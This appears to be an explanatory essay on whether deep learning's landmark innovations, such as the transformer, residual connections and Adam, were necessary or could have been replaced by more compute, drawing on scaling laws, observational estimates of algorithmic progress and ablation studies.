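# Were deep learning's landmark innovations necessary, or could other methods and more compute have replaced them?

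## What it means for an innovation to be necessary

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. During training, a program feeds the network examples and measures its error. It then computes the gradient, which is how the error would change with each parameter, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. Image recognition, machine translation and today's chatbots all use this procedure, along with a handful of later additions that textbooks treat as landmarks.

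Researchers disagree about how much those additions mattered, because compute grew at the same time. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train a model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that, over a decade, compute for language models grew by seven orders of magnitude, while better algorithms contributed a little over four. Older methods with more hardware might have achieved the same results, or they might have stalled.

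### The innovations in dispute

Eight inventions come up repeatedly, and three of them deal with sequences such as text. A recurrent network reads a sentence one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and carries a fixed-size internal state forward. In training, the gradient is multiplied at every step on its way back through the sequence, so it tends to shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The long short-term memory (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, eased this problem with a memory cell that the network updates by addition. In the version now standard, learned gates control what the cell takes in, keeps and outputs.

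Recurrent translation systems had to compress a whole source sentence into one vector before producing the first translated word. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this vector was a bottleneck. They proposed attention, which lets the system take a new average over the positions in the source sentence for each output word, weighted by their estimated relevance.

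The transformer keeps attention but removes recurrence. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) points out that a recurrent network must finish one position before starting the next, so a text of n tokens takes n sequential steps no matter how many processors are available. A signal from the first token to the last must also be preserved through up to n steps. In a self-attention layer, every position draws on every other directly, so the number of sequential steps and the longest path between tokens both stay constant as the text gets longer. However, the number of pairwise comparisons grows with the square of n.

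Three more inventions made it possible to train deeper networks. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(0, x). Older activation functions flatten out for large inputs, so their slope is close to zero and the gradient vanishes, whereas ReLU has a slope of one for every positive input. Normalization rescales the values inside a network during training to keep them in a stable range. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) rescaled each value using its mean and variance over the current batch of examples, and matched the best network on ImageNet, the standard image-recognition benchmark, in 7% of the training steps. In *Layer Normalization*, Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) instead used the mean and variance over the neurons of a layer for a single example, which made the method easy to use in recurrent networks. *On the Origin of Deep Learning*, a history of the field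 published in February 2017, rated layer normalization the less influential of the two, but the transformer, introduced four months later, used it in every block.

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so signals and gradients can bypass the layer. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced it because very deep networks did worse than shallower ones even on their training examples. This rules out overfitting, which is memorizing the training examples at the expense of the general pattern, as the cause.

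Dropout addresses overfitting by switching off a random share of the network's values at each training step, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. The eighth item is an optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) proposed one that adapts each parameter's step size using running estimates of the gradient and its square. This optimizer handles noisy or sparse gradients and usually needs little tuning.

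The 2017 transformer contains every invention on the list except the LSTM. It has a residual connection and layer normalization around each attention or feed-forward block, ReLU inside the feed-forward blocks, dropout at a rate of 10%, and Adam as its optimizer. Comparing the transformer with the LSTM may therefore mean comparing two combinations of inventions, and the result depends on which of the shared parts the experimenter also gave to the LSTM.

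### In principle, in practice, in history

People who call an innovation necessary can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

An innovation is necessary *in principle* if no other method can reach the same result, no matter how many resources it uses. The natural evidence for this is a mathematical proof, such as a proof that a state of fixed size cannot hold the information a task requires. A single working substitute refutes the claim, however inefficient it is.

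The residual connection shows the limits of this sense of "necessary". "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" points out that a deep network without residual connections can in principle do at least as well as a shallow one, because it could copy the shallow network's layers and have each extra layer pass its input through unchanged. In practice, training did not find such a solution. On ImageNet, the plain network with 18 layers had an error of 27.94%, while the one with 34 layers had 28.54%. With residual connections, the same increase in depth reduced the error from 27.88% to 25.03%, and the connections added no parameters and almost no compute. All of these networks used batch normalization, so normalization alone had not solved the problem. The paper conjectures that deep plain networks may converge exponentially slowly. If that is right, residual connections don't expand what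 a network can represent, and their whole value is in helping training find better solutions in a feasible time.

An innovation is necessary *in practice* if other methods would work, but not in a feasible time, because they would need more compute than anyone could buy. Testing such a claim requires knowing how much more compute the old method needs and how large compute budgets are, which changes over time. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold per year. At that rate, compute grows by a factor of 10 in about 20 months and by a factor of 1,000 in about five years, so an old method that needs that much more compute would become feasible after that long. This calculation is too favorable to the old method for two reasons. Developers raised their budgets partly because the new methods made the spending worthwhile. The calculation also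 counts operations rather than time, and a recurrent network that must take its steps one after another can take too long to train even if its total number of operations is within budget.

In the *historical* sense, an innovation is necessary if progress would have been long delayed without it. The evidence is who else was working on the problem, how close they were, and what they would have tried next. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* mentions highway networks, a design with gated shortcuts that appeared at about the same time as the paper's residual networks. *Attention Is All You Need* names ByteNet and ConvS2S, two convolutional systems that already processed all positions in parallel. These near misses suggest that the delay would have been short, though they cannot prove it. The essay *you could have invented transformers*, by contrast, describes the actual discovery as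 the product of a huge amount of trial and error. The history its title refers to is imaginary, written for teaching with the answer already known.

An invention can outperform every alternative and still have made little difference to history, because someone else would soon have found it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes roughly this case for the transformer: if its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, then on large enough hardware even a clumsy version would have beaten the LSTM by a wide margin, and somebody would have noticed before long. Conversely, an invention can have a substitute that needs little extra compute and still save the field ten years, if nobody learns how to make the substitute work until ten years later.

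### Loss and scaling laws

Comparing methods requires a common measure of quality. For language models, this is usually the loss, the model's average prediction error on held-out text, where lower is better. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. A loss of 2 means that the geometric mean of those probabilities was about 13.5%.

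Loss falls in a regular way as compute rises, and researchers summarize the regularity in a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates loss to compute, model size or data. The form that Gundlach and colleagues fit is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

where C is compute and L(C) is the lowest loss that the method reaches with it. E is the irreducible loss, the part that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, A·C^(−a), is the reducible loss. The coefficient A sets its height, and the scaling exponent a sets how fast it falls as compute grows.

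A new method can improve A or a, with very different effects. In a hypothetical example, the old method has E = 2, A = 4 and a = 0.25, with compute measured in arbitrary units. One new method halves A to 2, and another leaves A unchanged but doubles a to 0.5. The table shows how much compute each new method needs to match the old one, with the factor saved in brackets.

| Loss to match | Old method | New method with A halved | New method with a doubled |
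|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 16 | 1 (16×) | 4 (4×) |
| 3.00 | 256 | 16 (16×) | 16 (16×) |
| 2.50 | 4,096 | 256 (16×) | 64 (64×) |
| 2.25 | 65,536 | 4,096 (16×) | 256 (256×) |

Halving A saves a factor of 16 at every scale. Doubling a saves little at small scales, but the saving grows without limit as scale increases. An experimenter who tested only at the scale in the second row would see no difference between the two methods, and one who tested only at the scale in the first row would choose the wrong one. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, presents the same contrast graphically, with a better A shifting the whole line to the left and a better a tilting it.

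Real exponents are much smaller than these. The transformer fits that Gundlach and colleagues report and collect have exponents from about 0.09 to 0.15. Their own LSTM fit has a lower exponent than their transformer fit, which would mean that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. With an exponent of 0.1, doubling the compute removes only about 7% of the reducible loss, so a method that cuts that loss by 10% at equal compute has the same effect as nearly tripling the compute. Because small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute, small mistakes in tuning the older model can greatly inflate the newer one's measured advantage.

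If an old method levels off at a higher loss, E, than the new one, no amount of compute closes the gap, and the innovation is necessary in principle. Gundlach and colleagues treat E as a property of the text that is the same for every architecture. When they fitted each architecture family separately, E came out close to 1.9 each time. But the losses they compare are around 4.4 to 5.3, far above any floor, so they give little evidence of where the curves would level off.

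### The compute-equivalent gain

The quantity in brackets in the table is the compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines it as follows. Researchers train a model without the improvement, using compute C as efficiently as possible, and measure its performance. They do the same with the improvement, again using compute C. They then estimate C′, the compute a model without the improvement would need to reach the improved model's score. The gain is C′/C, the factor by which the older method's compute must rise to match the newer method.

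This measure was devised for techniques that developers add after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a calculator. The estimates came from published results, which often gave only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters and access to tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so on those benchmarks tool access was worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

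The same reasoning works for the transformer. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) reports that its smaller model scored 27.3 on English-to-German translation (in BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations) after 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP. Google's recurrent system GNMT scored 24.6 after 2.3 × 10^19, and an ensemble of such systems scored 26.3 after 1.8 × 10^20. The transformer therefore reduced the compute needed by a factor of at least about 7 compared with the single system, and at least about 55 compared with the ensemble. Both bounds assume that the older systems used their compute well. An ensemble probably doesn't, so 7 is the safer number. The difference between the bounds shows how much the estimate depends on what the older method would have done with more compute.

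Davidson and colleagues state the gain as a single number, relative to a model family and to the scale of the experiment. Gundlach and colleagues turn it into a function. Their f(C) is the factor such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If both methods obey scaling laws with the same E, the old one with A and a and the new one with A′ and a′, then setting the losses equal gives

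f(C) = (A/A′)^(1/a′) · C^(1 − a/a′)

When the exponents are equal, the second factor is 1 and the gain is scale-invariant, so a single experiment at any scale is enough to measure it. When a′ is larger than a, the gain is scale-dependent and grows as a power of compute, so a figure like "the transformer is worth 60 times the compute" is meaningful only with the scale at which it holds. If the old method stops improving before reaching the target, f is undefined there.

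The measure also misses some benefits of an innovation, because it relies on comparing losses, and a run that breaks down halfway has no final loss to compare. Gundlach and colleagues note that some of the changes they tested, including a newer form of normalization, save few FLOP but make training more stable and reliable.

### The main positions

Some argue that more compute could not have replaced the transformer, because recurrent networks had stopped improving when given more of it. Others argue that convolutional or recurrent networks would have worked about as well with enough tuning.

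Others give most of the credit to data. Beren Millidge argues for this view in *most algorithmic progress is data progress*, and Patel and Han (2026) measure the effect in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained combinations of public model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, and found that at 10^19 FLOP better data was worth a factor of 12.0 in compute and better models a factor of 3.7. They warn against treating this as a verdict on model research, and offer a fourth position, that the innovations mattered chiefly because they made large amounts of compute usable at all, by keeping gradients from exploding and memory from running out as models grew. The factor of 3.7 also measures only progress made after the landmark innovations, because the oldest recipe they tested, GPT-2's, was already a transformer with residual connections and layer normalization.

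## Estimates from the record of published models

Most estimates of how much compute new methods save come from existing models. A researcher collects each model's score, training compute and publication date, then works out how much of the rise in scores the extra compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists measure total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labor and capital don't account for. The remainder includes everything the researcher left out of the equation, so it reflects better data and changes in how people run the tests as well as better architectures and optimizers.

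### Image recognition

The simplest method is to fix a level of performance and find the least compute that reaches it each year. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used the ImageNet accuracy of AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. By 2019, reaching that accuracy took 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Hardware that doubled in efficiency every two years would have become about 11 times as efficient over the same period.

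Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold gain, but it would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 passes through the training images, so part of the saving came from removing unnecessary training. Their method also measures only the compute needed to repeat a known result. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* says that a new capability first takes a great deal of compute, and that refined versions then need much less. The game-playing system AlphaZero, for instance, matched its predecessor AlphaGo Zero a year later with an eighth of the compute. Savings like these don't show how far the older method could have gone with more compute.

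Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a scaling law to ImageNet results instead of tracking a single threshold. They estimated that better algorithms halved the compute requirement every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They divided the credit between algorithms and compute using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over the different orders in which the factors could be added. The two received roughly equal credit. Neither study assigns a share to residual connections, batch normalization or any other single invention.

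### Language models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the same approach to text. They gathered over 400 models from about 200 papers and 25 evaluations of their own, and found the necessary information for 231 of them. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and the test texts are Penn Treebank and two collections of Wikipedia articles. To stop a few papers from dominating, they kept at most three models per paper in the main analysis.

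Their equation starts from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, in which loss depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. They added the date:

L = A·N^(−α)·e^(−g·t) + B·D^(−β)·e^(−h·t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, α and β are scaling exponents, and g and h are the yearly improvements that don't come from changes in N and D. The equation has no irreducible loss term because the data were too noisy to estimate one. Adding the term as a check gave similar rates of progress.

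A year of progress lowers the second term by the same factor as multiplying the dataset by e^(h/β), so h/β is the growth rate of "effective data". Likewise, g/α is the growth rate of "effective parameters". Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two. In the first version of the paper, h/β is 0.036/0.040, or 0.90 per year, and g/α is 0.004/0.068, or about 0.06. Their sum implies that efficiency doubles in a little under nine months. Ho and colleagues refitted the equation to resampled data and obtained a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. The separate estimates of g and h are not statistically distinguishable from zero, although their combined effect is.

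Ho and colleagues extrapolated from 2014 to 2023 and estimated a total saving of about 22,000-fold. Because the saving compounds, the total is extremely sensitive to the rate. Over nine years, a halving time of 14.3 months gives a saving of about 190-fold, while 4.5 months gives about 17 million-fold. They call the extrapolation naive and note that they observe no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so compute contributed more than algorithms even if the saving was 22,000-fold.

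### The transformer's share

Ho and colleagues' main equation includes a model's date but not its architecture. When they use it to compare a 2016 LSTM with a 2018 transformer, they attribute about 79% of the improvement to the larger number of parameters and about 21% to better algorithms. The 21% is based on two years of average algorithmic progress, so it doesn't measure the transformer's own contribution.

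To isolate the architecture's effect, they multiplied the predicted loss by an extra constant for the 103 transformers in the data but not for the 127 other models, most of them recurrent networks. In the fitted model, a transformer's loss is 4.6% lower than that of another architecture with the same N, D and date. They converted this into a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, which in log terms is about a fifth of the 22,000-fold total, or nearly two years of algorithmic progress.

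The gain is this large because the fitted curve is very flat. With an exponent of 0.1, in line with the transformer fits of Gundlach and colleagues, a 4.6% reduction would equal a gain of only a factor of 1.6. That is not a corrected estimate, because refitting with a steeper curve would also change the 4.6%, but the estimated gain clearly depends on the exponent.

The version of the paper published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has somewhat different numbers, after Ho and colleagues rechecked the data and fixed errors.

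| Estimate | First version (95% interval) | NeurIPS version (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Halving time of required compute, preferred equation | 8.4 months (4.5–14.3) | 6.1 months (3.3–11.3) |
| Reduction in loss from the transformer | 4.6% (3.0–7.0%) | 5.4% (3.8–6.9%) |
| Transformer's gain at 10^22 FLOP | 6.6× (3.2–28.2) | 8.4× (4.2–19.5) |
| Transformer's gain at 10^25 FLOP | 7.2× (3.3–45.7) | 9.6× (4.3–34.5) |
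| Transformer's share of all gains, in log terms | about 20% | about 23% |

Gundlach and colleagues nevertheless write that Ho and colleagues attribute a 60-fold gain to the move from LSTMs to transformers. Neither version of Ho and colleagues' paper arrives at that number. Both mention, as an illustration, an older finding that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 recurrent system on English-to-French translation with 61 times less compute. VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins publicly tracking AI model efficiency* confirms that this comparison comes from Hernandez and Brown's survey for OpenAI. Gundlach and colleagues probably rounded this number and credited it to the wrong study, though this is an inference.

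The 61 compares two systems and includes everything that changed in translation over three years, while the 7.2 is an average over many models after subtracting the general trend. Confusing them matters because Gundlach and colleagues describe their own experimental result, about 77 at 2017 levels of compute, as slightly larger than earlier estimates. That result is about 8 to 12 times the medians in the table and above the top of every interval.

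Taken at face value, the statistical estimate implies that growth in compute could soon have matched the transformer's gain. If compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, they grow by a factor of 7.2 in about 17 months and by 45.7 in under three years. But the equation gives transformers and recurrent networks the same scaling exponents, so it can't show an advantage that grows with scale. Ho and colleagues also tried an equation with separate exponents, and it predicted held-out models about as well, so these data can't determine whether the exponents differ.

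Two other changes happened around the same time as the transformer and may have inflated its estimated gain. One was the switch from whole words to word pieces as tokens. Ho and colleagues cite a case in which this switch alone reduced an LSTM's perplexity, the exponential of its loss, by 30%. For a model with a loss of 4, that is a 9% reduction in loss, more than the effect they credit to the transformer. They expect the switch to exaggerate progress from about the time of the first GPT model, although adding vocabulary size to the equation hardly changed the overall rate. The other change was longer context. By their rough calculation, its yearly effect on loss was 10 to 60% as large as that of algorithmic progress, and they did not control for it. They also note that the estimated gain could be too low if the transformer made it practical to use large amounts of compute, because the equation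 would then attribute some of the architecture's effect to compute.

### Selection bias

The equation above makes efficiency depend only on the date, which assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, finds this hard to believe. It would mean, for example, that in 2025 Anthropic's algorithms were no better than xAI's, and xAI's no better than those of university researchers. Differences between laboratories' algorithms distort the estimates mainly when they are related to the size of the laboratories' training runs. They are related, because laboratories choose that size after seeing how well their algorithms work, for instance in smaller experiments.

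If the laboratories with the best algorithms also have the largest datasets, the estimated effect of data, β, includes improvements that came from algorithms. β is then too high, and the estimated rate of progress, h/β, is too low. The opposite can happen if a laboratory with excellent algorithms already leads the market and sees no need for a huge dataset, which makes β too low and progress look faster than it was.

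Whitfill is unsure which effect dominates but notes that experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If selection bias explained the whole difference, Ho and colleagues would have overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Because the rate compounds, correcting it across the whole trend would shrink nine years of progress from 22,000-fold to about threefold.

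He also ran simulations with the real dates and dataset sizes and a true progress rate of 45% a year. The standard method gave a rate of 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and unobserved algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much he assumed laboratories differ, and he warns against taking the exact values seriously.

Ho and colleagues had already noticed the low exponent and offered another explanation. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and in that range the steep scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues looks much like an older, flatter one. Whitfill accepts that the two estimates of β could differ for many reasons besides selection. A threefold total is also hard to reconcile with direct comparisons, which don't use β. When Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched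 Megatron-LM, a large transformer, they found that the compute requirement halved every 11.7 months. At that rate it would fall about 600-fold in nine years. But they put little weight on this check because few models qualify and the result changes with the reference model. The agreement among their alternative equations doesn't answer Whitfill's argument either, since those equations also make progress depend on the date.

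In a 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, one of the paper's two joint first authors, concedes that the assumption of equal software quality is clearly false and calls Whitfill's argument potentially devastating. Whitfill had also found a bug in the code that had little effect on the numbers. Using updated data, Ho now puts the paper's estimate at a threefold gain per year, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64. Ranges in the wider literature extend from about 1.1 to 300.

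Even so, Ho's best guess rose to about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This estimate covers all of training, including the stages after pre-training, which the 2024 paper left out. He still expects the true rate to be at least several-fold, partly because the results of different methods are all consistent with that. He also makes a simple comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. After the same amount of training compute, gpt-oss-20b does much better on a test of general knowledge, which works out to a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

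Ho now mainly doubts that the trend measures new algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would make the later model about a million times more efficient, yet their architectures are not very different. He suspects that much of the efficiency gain comes from better data and from a few older innovations that improve efficiency more as compute grows. A faster overall trend is therefore not evidence that the field depended on steady invention.

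### Methods that nobody scaled up

Correcting the bias would not fill the gaps in the record. Epoch AI's post gives the example of GPT-4 at ten times the size with the techniques of its day. Nobody published such a model, so observational data can't show how good it would have been. The same is true of a recurrent network trained with modern amounts of compute. The gain of 7.2 applies at 10^25 FLOP, a thousand times the upper end of the range that contains most of the models, so the recurrent network's loss at that scale is a prediction from the fitted curve. The regression can't show whether the network's real curve flattens earlier than the fitted one, or whether years of tuning would have lowered it.

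Ho and colleagues tried to estimate how fast the transformer's rivals were improving by fitting the equation to non-transformer models alone. The central estimate was a halving time of 8.8 months, almost the same as for the full dataset, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that efficiency got worse, so the data are compatible with rapid progress, no progress and decline. Even a precise estimate could not have settled what would have happened without the transformer, because its success changed what researchers worked on. If recurrent networks improved more slowly after most researchers had moved to transformers, the slowdown could reflect lost interest as easily as a technical limit.

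Newer datasets have a similar problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic progress by scores on many benchmarks instead of loss, but too few of its starting models span several orders of magnitude of compute to show whether gains depend on scale. Whitfill suggests looking for events that changed laboratories' compute but not the quality of their algorithms, or running experiments in which the researcher assigns the algorithm and the compute. Ho and colleagues also consider experiments the better way to measure the effect of a specific innovation.

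## Removing one component at a time

An ablation is an experiment that removes one component of a system, or replaces it with an older version, and measures how much worse the system performs. The experimenter decides what changes, so the selection bias that Whitfill described doesn't arise. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations to find which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated. At small scale, the changes they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10.

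### Small transformers with older parts

Gundlach and colleagues started from a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The newer parts they tested included SwiGLU, rotary position encoding and RMSNorm. SwiGLU is an activation function that applies two linear transformations to its input, passes one result through a nonlinearity and multiplies it by the other. Rotary position encoding rotates each token's vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that attention depends on the distance between tokens. RMSNorm is a simpler version of layer normalization that doesn't subtract the mean.

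For each version of the network, they tried at least three learning rates, which set the size of the parameter changes. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version achieved.

| Older version | Newer version | Gain from the newer version |
|---|---|---|
| GeLU activation | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Sinusoidal position encoding | Rotary | 1.44× |
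| RMSNorm after each block | RMSNorm before each block | 1.87× |
| Layer normalization before each block | RMSNorm before each block | 1.09× |
| Other learning-rate schedules | Cosine decay | Less than 5% apart |
| Gradient descent with momentum | AdamW, a variant of Adam | 1.67× |

Every gain is below 2. But every run used attention, residual connections and normalization. Except for the optimizer test, the runs compare versions of an invention, so they can't show whether a network could work without it.

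Multiplying the gains together overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "Retro" transformer that combined the older activation, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The four separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern transformer's measured advantage over the retro one was only 1.33. Its measured advantage over an LSTM was 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the gains. Nearly all of that discrepancy comes from the same four changes, because the step from the LSTM to the retro transformer is a factor of about 6 in both calculations. All three models used AdamW, so the 7.9 doesn't include any gain from the optimizer.

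Gundlach and colleagues compare an old component in a modern network to a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T did, because the engine doesn't suit the other parts. Likewise, the old component may do more harm in a modern network than it did in the network it was designed for. The direction of the error fits this explanation. Removing all the components together does less harm than the product predicts, which is what happens when components depend on one another. If two components did the same job, removing one would do little harm while the other remained, and removing both would do more harm than the product predicts. An ablation therefore measures how much today's design relies on a component. If nobody had invented that component, designers would have tuned everything else to work without it, and the loss might have been much smaller.

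The size of the overlap is uncertain. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many runs, but comparing individual training curves gives 2.7 (and 5.9 instead of 7.9 against the LSTM). Gundlach and colleagues didn't fit scaling curves for most of the individual components, so 2.7 is probably the fairer number to compare with 3.55. Using 2.7, multiplying the separate gains of the four changes overstates their combined gain by only about 30%. The gain is modest either way, because with training compute growing 4.1-fold a year, developers could have made up a factor of 1.33 in about two and a half months and a factor of 2.7 in about eight.

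In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) added components to a plain version of GPT-2 rather than removing them. They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps and counted how many steps each version needed to match the plain model's final loss. In the smaller model, layer normalization reduced the number of steps by a factor of 1.84 and rotary encoding by 1.87. Combining both with FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention that barely changes the number of steps, reduced it by a factor of 3.48, close to the 3.65 obtained by multiplying the three separate factors. The effects of components may overlap less when researchers add them to a plain network, where nothing else has been tuned to fit them.

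In the larger model, which was twice the size, the combined gain fell by nearly half, to 1.80. Sanderson and colleagues call these innovations compute-independent, meaning that they help at every scale, but the gain was not constant across the two sizes. It is unclear whether the decline would continue, because only two sizes were tested and the runs stopped far short of the roughly 600,000 steps the full model needs to converge.

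### Improvements that fail to transfer

By 2021, researchers had proposed dozens of changes to the transformer, but few had caught on. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 of these changes in a single codebase and tested them in a model with 223 million parameters, using the same training settings. Most of the changes made no meaningful difference to performance on language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation.

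Some of the changes that did help were minor, such as new activation functions and RMSNorm. Others added parameters or made the model slower. The rest came from the codebase that Narang and colleagues used for their tests, which led them to suspect that improvements often depend on implementation details. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code for mistakes, and the six who replied found none.

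Identical settings can be unfair to a method that needs different ones. Narang and colleagues tested this with the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Its loss had been 2.40, compared with 2.18 for the standard transformer, so they tried 25 other configurations. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 of the 25 still fell short.

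Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 19 newer changes, in models with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 23 billion tokens. They scored each model by its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. With 19 comparisons, a few will look like improvements by luck, so they measured how much the baseline's score varied between random seeds and set a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. Only two changes passed, and the better one raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Five made the model significantly worse.

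One of the two successes, HybridNorm, normalizes before the attention blocks and after the feed-forward blocks. At 3 billion parameters, training with it broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 in all three attempts. A compute-equivalent gain calculated from the loss can also miss most of the damage a change does. Attention normally uses softmax, which makes the weights on different positions sum to one. Replacing it with a function that sets each weight independently raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points.

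These results could mean that the original transformer was already close to the best design of its kind, or that inventors had tuned their improvements to one setting. Narang and colleagues raise both possibilities and lean toward the second. Neither study shows that the transformer was necessary, because nearly all the changes they tested were small. Zhao and colleagues also deliberately left out alternatives such as linear attention.

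### Adam against gradient descent

The Adam optimizer is a more direct test of whether an invention is replaceable, because its alternative is older and simpler. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, which it estimates from a batch of examples. With momentum, it uses a running average of recent gradients, but it still lacks Adam's separate step size for each parameter. Until about 2018, many researchers preferred SGD with momentum because the networks it trained did better on unseen data. Transformer language models seemed to be an exception, and some researchers reported that SGD could not train them at all.

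In *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025), Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto looked for conditions in which SGD does work. They trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens and tuned the learning rate and momentum for both optimizers. The table gives perplexity on held-out text (lower is better).

| Sequences per batch | Adam | SGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.8 | 30.8 |
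| 256 | 28.2 | 33.1 |
| 1,024 | 29.4 | 65.9 |

With the smallest batch, SGD's loss was about 2% higher. If the irreducible loss is 1.9 and the scaling exponent is 0.1, as in the fits discussed earlier, this difference is equivalent to a factor of about 1.6 in compute. This rough estimate is close to the factor of 1.67 that Gundlach and colleagues measured, also with 64 sequences per batch.

In longer runs with even smaller batches, SGD closed the gap and finished ahead of Adam, both in a model with 410 million parameters and batches of 8 and in one with a billion parameters and batches of 16. Both runs used high momentum and gradient clipping, which limits the size of the gradient at each step. Without clipping, SGD did equally well at small batch sizes but diverged at large ones.

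Srećković and colleagues explain the importance of batch size with a simplified model. Suppose that the true gradient for some parameter is g, and that a single example gives a noisy estimate of it with standard deviation σ. Averaging over a batch of B examples reduces the noise to σ/√B. The expected SGD step is proportional to g, whatever the batch size. Adam behaves roughly like a simpler method that looks only at the sign of the estimated gradient and moves the parameter by a fixed amount. The expected value of that sign is

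erf(√(B/2) · g/σ)

where erf is a function that rises almost linearly near zero and then levels off at 1. While noise dominates, the expected progress of the sign method therefore grows in proportion to √B. SGD gets no such boost, so early in training its progress depends mainly on the number of steps.

SGD learns very slowly with large batches, but it can catch up given enough steps. However, developers need large batches to divide the work among many processors. The billion-parameter run took five days on one GPU to process about 14 billion tokens, and with SGD, adding more GPUs could not have shortened it much. Adam is therefore unnecessary in principle, and in small-batch training it reduces compute by less than a factor of 2. Its main practical advantage is that it lets large runs finish in a reasonable time. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer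 trained with SGD and batches of more than 128. Below that limit, SGD and AdamW had similar scaling exponents.

Newer optimizers have not fully replaced Adam either. Muon, introduced in 2024, is designed for a network's hidden layers. Srećković and colleagues noted in 2025 that most implementations still used AdamW for the normalization layers, the token embeddings and the output layer.

### The disputed total since 2018

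Estimates of the combined effect of all refinements since the first transformers differ by a factor of hundreds. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks that changes to the learning algorithm itself have probably improved compute efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. He allows a factor of 2 to 3 for mixture-of-experts, which activates only part of a network for each token, less than 1.5 for the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for those they didn't, such as Muon. At the upper end, these multiply to 9. The 1.5 depends on Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 1.33, and with their alternative figure of 2.7 the total would be about 16. Byrnes says that he is not an expert and has no experience of training language models.

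Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. Over seven years, that rate would give a factor of about 16,000. Byrnes takes Amodei to be claiming at least 3,000, which he finds very hard to believe. Some commenters replied that Amodei was describing the rate in 2025. In the passage Byrnes quotes, Amodei also mentions a 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold a year, which would give a factor of only about 38 over seven years. The seven-year total therefore depends heavily on when progress is supposed to have accelerated.

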